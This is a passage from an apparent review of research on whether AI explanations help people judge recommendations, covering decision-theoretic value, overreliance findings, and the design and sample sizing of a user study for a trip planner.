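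| Prediction | Says what the planner will recommend | Works out its advice if packed china breaks on 6 percent of trips |
| Spotting errors | Rejects a bad recommendation | Notices that the plan assumes the landlord will wait |
| A better plan | Ends up with a plan that suits them better | Prefers the revised plan to the original a week later |

A high score on one measure doesn't guarantee a high score on another. The mover may correctly predict that the planner will recommend staying home if 6 percent of trips break the china, but still overlook the landlord because the model doesn't include him. A mover who notices the problem may still respond badly, by cancelling the trip when a phone call would have been enough.

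Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found that people can prefer explanations that are less helpful for catching an AI's errors. In one experiment, people looked at pictures of meals and predicted whether a simulated AI would classify them as high in fat. In another, people classified the meals themselves with the AI's advice, which was sometimes wrong. Some explanations listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised, and others showed four similar meals. People predicting the AI's answers preferred the similar meals. People making their own decisions preferred the ingredient lists, even though they recognised the AI's errors better with the similar meals.

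Ratings can also fail to reflect a real benefit. In the supervised housing search by Viappiani and colleagues, students gave the tool an average of 4.1 out of 5, and ratings did not differ significantly between versions, even though the suggestions had helped students find their favourite flat. In Eifler's rover task, by contrast, users rated the explanations highly but did no better with them.

Letting people revise a plan can make it worse. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people supervised an AI assistant on tasks such as bank transactions and travel bookings, and about half of them could edit its plans before it carried them out. Editing raised the quality of the worst plan from 2 to about 2.3 on a five-point scale, but it lowered the average scores of three perfect plans from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. People also rarely recognised which plans needed work. For each of the three flawed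 plans, at most 27 percent of any group said they distrusted it.

### What an explanation is worth for a decision

Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that an explanation is valuable only if it improves performance on a stated task. The team first has to define the available actions, the possible states of the world, the utility of each action in each state, and how often the states and the available information occur together. It can then calculate three quantities:

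- theoretic value = R(all information) − R(no information)
- human-complementary value = R(all information) − R(user's unaided decision)
- behavioural value = B(with explanation) − B(without explanation)

R is the expected utility a perfect decision maker would achieve with the information in brackets, and B is the average utility real users achieve. The theoretic value is the most that any explanation could add for someone who knows only how common each state is. The human-complementary value is the amount of useful information that remains after taking the user's own decision as a clue to what they know. The behavioural value is the effect an experiment measures.

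Suppose there are road works on 40 percent of days. Packed china breaks on 11 percent of trips on those days and 1 percent on clear days, which gives the original average of 5 percent. Driving half a load is worth 0.99 × 6 − 1 = 4.94 on a clear day and 0.89 × 6 − 11 = −5.66 during road works. Someone who doesn't know whether there are road works today should drive, for an expected utility of 0.70. Knowing would let them drive only on clear days, which raises the expected utility to 0.6 × 4.94 = 2.96. The theoretic value of knowing is the difference, 2.26.

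When there are road works, the planner explains, "Stay at home, because road works raise the chance of breakage from 1 to 11 percent." This explanation includes everything needed for the decision, but it doesn't change what one mover does, because they commute along this road and already stay at home whenever there are works. A newcomer who knows nothing about the road ignores advice that comes without a reason but follows half of the warnings that include one.

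| | Commuter | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| Human-complementary value | 0 | 2.26 |
| Behavioural value | 0 | 1.13 |

The explanation adds nothing for the commuter, whose own decisions already reflect the state of the road. It could even do harm, with a behavioural value of −0.23, if the planner's data miss road works on one in ten of the days that have them and "the road is clear" persuades the commuter to drive.

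Hullman and colleagues also prove that an explanation adds nothing for a perfect decision maker who already has the planner's inputs and its recommendation. The program computes the explanation from these, so they could do the same. Real users can benefit because they draw wrong conclusions from the facts or fail to choose the best action given what they believe. A team should say in advance which of these mistakes its explanation is meant to correct.

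The researchers then reanalysed two earlier studies. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, so much of the benefit may not have come from the content of the explanation. In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Most of these explanations contained almost no useful information that people's judgments didn't already reflect. A pilot without explanations could have shown this before the main study.

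This method requires a way to tell which decision is right. A hotel review is either deceptive or not, but there is no independent fact about what half a load of china is worth to the mover. To apply the method to preferences, a team has to either assign the utilities or rely on the user's later judgment.

### The average effect

The most recent meta-analysis suggests that explanations usually add little to AI advice. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people chose between two answers. AI advice with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no help, but by only 0.09 (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16) over the same kind of advice without an explanation. With an improvement of 0.09, the average person given an explanation would do better than about 54 percent of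 people given only the advice.

Even this may be too high. The improvement was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05, not significantly different from zero, in those with a low risk. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that listed important inputs, gave similar examples, or described changes that would have altered the result.

These studies tested explanations of predictions, such as whether a review was deceptive. Explanations may help a planner's users more, because only the users know what they want. Sukkerd's robot experiment supports this, since people who saw alternative routes were much better at recognising a route that didn't match their priorities. But that was one experiment with prices set by the researchers, and a team would need a specific reason to expect a large benefit from its own explanations.

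### When explanations lead people to accept wrong advice

Overreliance means accepting incorrect output from an AI system. To measure it, researchers have to record what people choose before they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes. People who were right at first can reject wrong advice or follow it, and people who were wrong can follow correct advice or reject it. Cases where the person and the program agreed from the start can't be used to measure reliance.

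An explanation can raise people's overall accuracy without making them better at recognising bad advice. Suppose the advice is right 75 percent of the time, and the explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. If they are choosing between two answers, their accuracy rises by 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 points.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar pattern among 240 people who judged used-car prices with an AI's help. Explanations improved accuracy by making people follow the advice more often, but didn't help them reject wrong advice. Some participants could also see separate assessments based on the car's photos and on its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, people followed the advice more often, even though the researchers had made it right 75 percent of the time in both cases.

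More detail can make overreliance worse. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several kinds of AI help with no help. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its judgment, evidence and reasoning together had less than half the odds of answering correctly that unassisted people had. Those who saw only the judgment, or only material without a judgment, did not do significantly worse than unassisted people. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the most misleading format depended on people's experience with AI. People with no experience switched to a wrong suggestion most often when they saw text explanations (73 percent of the time), while experienced people did so most often with bar charts (59 percent).

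Asking users about their preferences can have the same effect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person received three responses, one that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one requirement.

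| Response | Accepted unchanged without questions | Accepted unchanged after questions |
|---|---|---|
| Met every requirement | 61% | 76% |
| Broke one requirement | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also accepted more responses, which was partly reasonable because the responses now matched their stated preferences. But the responses still broke some requirements, and people missed these errors most often in the parts of the decision that the questions had covered. They accepted 60 percent of responses with an error in one of those parts, compared with 43 percent of responses with an error elsewhere. A planner that has just asked the mover about breakage should therefore make it especially clear whether its plan stays within their limit.

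A study of hospital staff suggests one way this could happen in planning. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tracked the eyes of 16 nurses and ward managers as they considered six suggested changes to a roster. With explanations, the share of viewing time they spent on the roster itself fell from 73 to 65 percent. They accepted about as many suggestions as before, on average 4.50 compared with 4.44. The study did not measure whether they accepted the right ones, so it can't show whether spending less time looking at the roster mattered.

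### When explanations help people reject it

Other studies have found explanations that reduce overreliance. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made decisions more accurate. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites another in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that explanations were associated with more accurate final decisions when people without medical training interpreted radiology reports.

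An older approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which this worked better than the other ways of presenting advice. People who see that their answer differs from the program's have a reason to examine its explanation. This takes extra effort, which may be acceptable for a hospital roster but not for choosing a restaurant.

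*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argued that the results were mixed because an explanation helps only if the user can check the recommendation with it. A mover who has driven the road often can do this with "Pack half if you expect china to break on fewer than one trip in 18", but not with a list of the planner's most important inputs. Hullman and colleagues think the requirement is too strict, because information that doesn't verify anything can still help people use what they know. For example, a warning that the planner is often wrong about country roads could prompt the mover to trust their own experience there.

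### A test that a team could run

Suppose a team has built a planner for weekend trips and wants to know whether its explanations help. It could take these steps:

1. Run a small pilot without explanations to see which flawed plans people already reject. An explanation has little to add in those cases, so the team should replace them with harder ones.
2. Recruit people who are about to plan a real trip. Ask them to write down their requirements and choose from a short list of plans before they see any advice.
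3. Assign each person at random to a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation with text of the same length that only describes the plan. Give everyone the same tools for revising it.
4. Show each person eight recommendations, two for their own trip and six for fictional travellers with assigned utilities. Make half of each kind flawed, without announcing it.
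5. Record whether people accept, reject or revise each plan, and save every version.
6. A week later, show people the versions of their own plan before and after each revision, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which they would rather have.
7. Tell them which recommendations were flawed before they book anything.

The team should create the flawed plans by altering the model. It could delete a requirement, change a probability, halve a weight or remove an option, then let the program explain the result as it normally would. If someone wrote the explanations by hand, the flaws might be easier or harder to spot than in the program's own explanations. The team also has to check that each change makes the recommendation worse, since many changes to a model don't affect which plan it recommends.

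The version with plain descriptive text is included because random highlighting also helped people in the hotel-review study. If people do equally well with the description and the explanation, they may have benefited from spending longer on the plan. Questions about satisfaction and about what the planner would recommend should come at the end, because they encourage people to study the explanation more closely than they otherwise would.

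The main results are the shares of sound and flawed recommendations that people accept, and the number of revisions that users later judge to have made a plan better or worse. If explanations raise both acceptance rates by the same amount, they are persuasive but don't help people tell good plans from bad.

The team should count revisions per person. Suppose 100 people get explanations and another 100 don't. The group with explanations makes 80 revisions, of which 48 improve the plan and 12 make it worse. The other group makes 40, of which 28 improve it and 4 make it worse. The group with explanations has a lower success rate (60 percent versus 70) but a larger net gain (36 improvements versus 24).

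### How many people to recruit

For a comparison between two groups, the usual formula for the number of people in each is

n ≈ 15.7 / d²,

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 percent significance level. A difference of 0.5 requires 63 people per group, but Haag's average of 0.09 requires about 1,940. A review of 20 studies of explainability, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, found an average sample of 285. Split into two groups, that is enough to detect a difference of about 0.33, so many studies of this size would miss an effect as small as Haag's.

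*Plan-Then-Execute* shows how much the required sample size depends on the assumed effect size. The study needed 244 people across four groups, based on an effect size equivalent to about 0.5 between two groups. It recruited 347 to allow for exclusions and kept 248.

For the weekend planner, suppose the smallest benefit worth having is a drop from 50 to 40 percent in how often people accept flawed plans. Detecting it takes about 385 independent judgments per version. Each person judges four flawed plans, but a trusting person will tend to accept all of them, so one person's judgments are correlated. If the correlation is 0.3, the team needs 385 × 1.9 / 4, or about 183 people per version, and roughly 550 in total. Estimates from the later judgments of people's own trips will be less precise, because each person judges only two.

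In a simpler design, researchers show everyone the recommendation first and the explanation afterwards, and record their choice at each stage. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses similar stages to separate the effect of the advice from that of its explanation. However, asking people to choose again may make them more careful, so the result might not carry over to ordinary use.

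### Assigned preferences and simulated users

Assigned utilities give the team a known right answer, but participants may not care about them. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people accepted 24 percent of the faulty paragraphs whose errors they later said they had noticed. Some may have decided that a requirement they hadn't chosen wasn't important. Others may have missed the error and only believed they had noticed it after the researchers pointed it out. Experiments with assigned utilities, like Eifler's, also don't test whether explanations help people discover what they want.

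People's own trips avoid these problems but have no answer key. A week later, users who recognise the plan they worked on may defend it, even if it is unlabelled. Their preferences may also have changed, for instance because rain is now forecast. The team can use both kinds of task and compare the results. If explanations help with the fictional travellers but not with people's own trips, users may have learned to solve the researchers' exercise without getting better plans for themselves.

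Simulated users make it practical to test hundreds of versions, but their behaviour depends on what the designer assumes. Viappiani and colleagues therefore used theirs only to choose a method, which they then tested on students. Hullman and colleagues used a language model to simulate people deciding whether another model had learned from toxic comments. The simulating model's accuracy rose by up to 4 percentage points with explanations, but this doesn't show that people would improve by as much.

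The check on ReSHAPE's simulated users compared their choices with students' choices, but it didn't compare their responses to explanations. Some of Zheng's participants may have skimmed plans because the program seemed to understand them. A simulated user that compares every plan with a stored list of preferences will never do this. The team could use simulated users to find broken explanations and remove weak versions, then measure overreliance only with real people.
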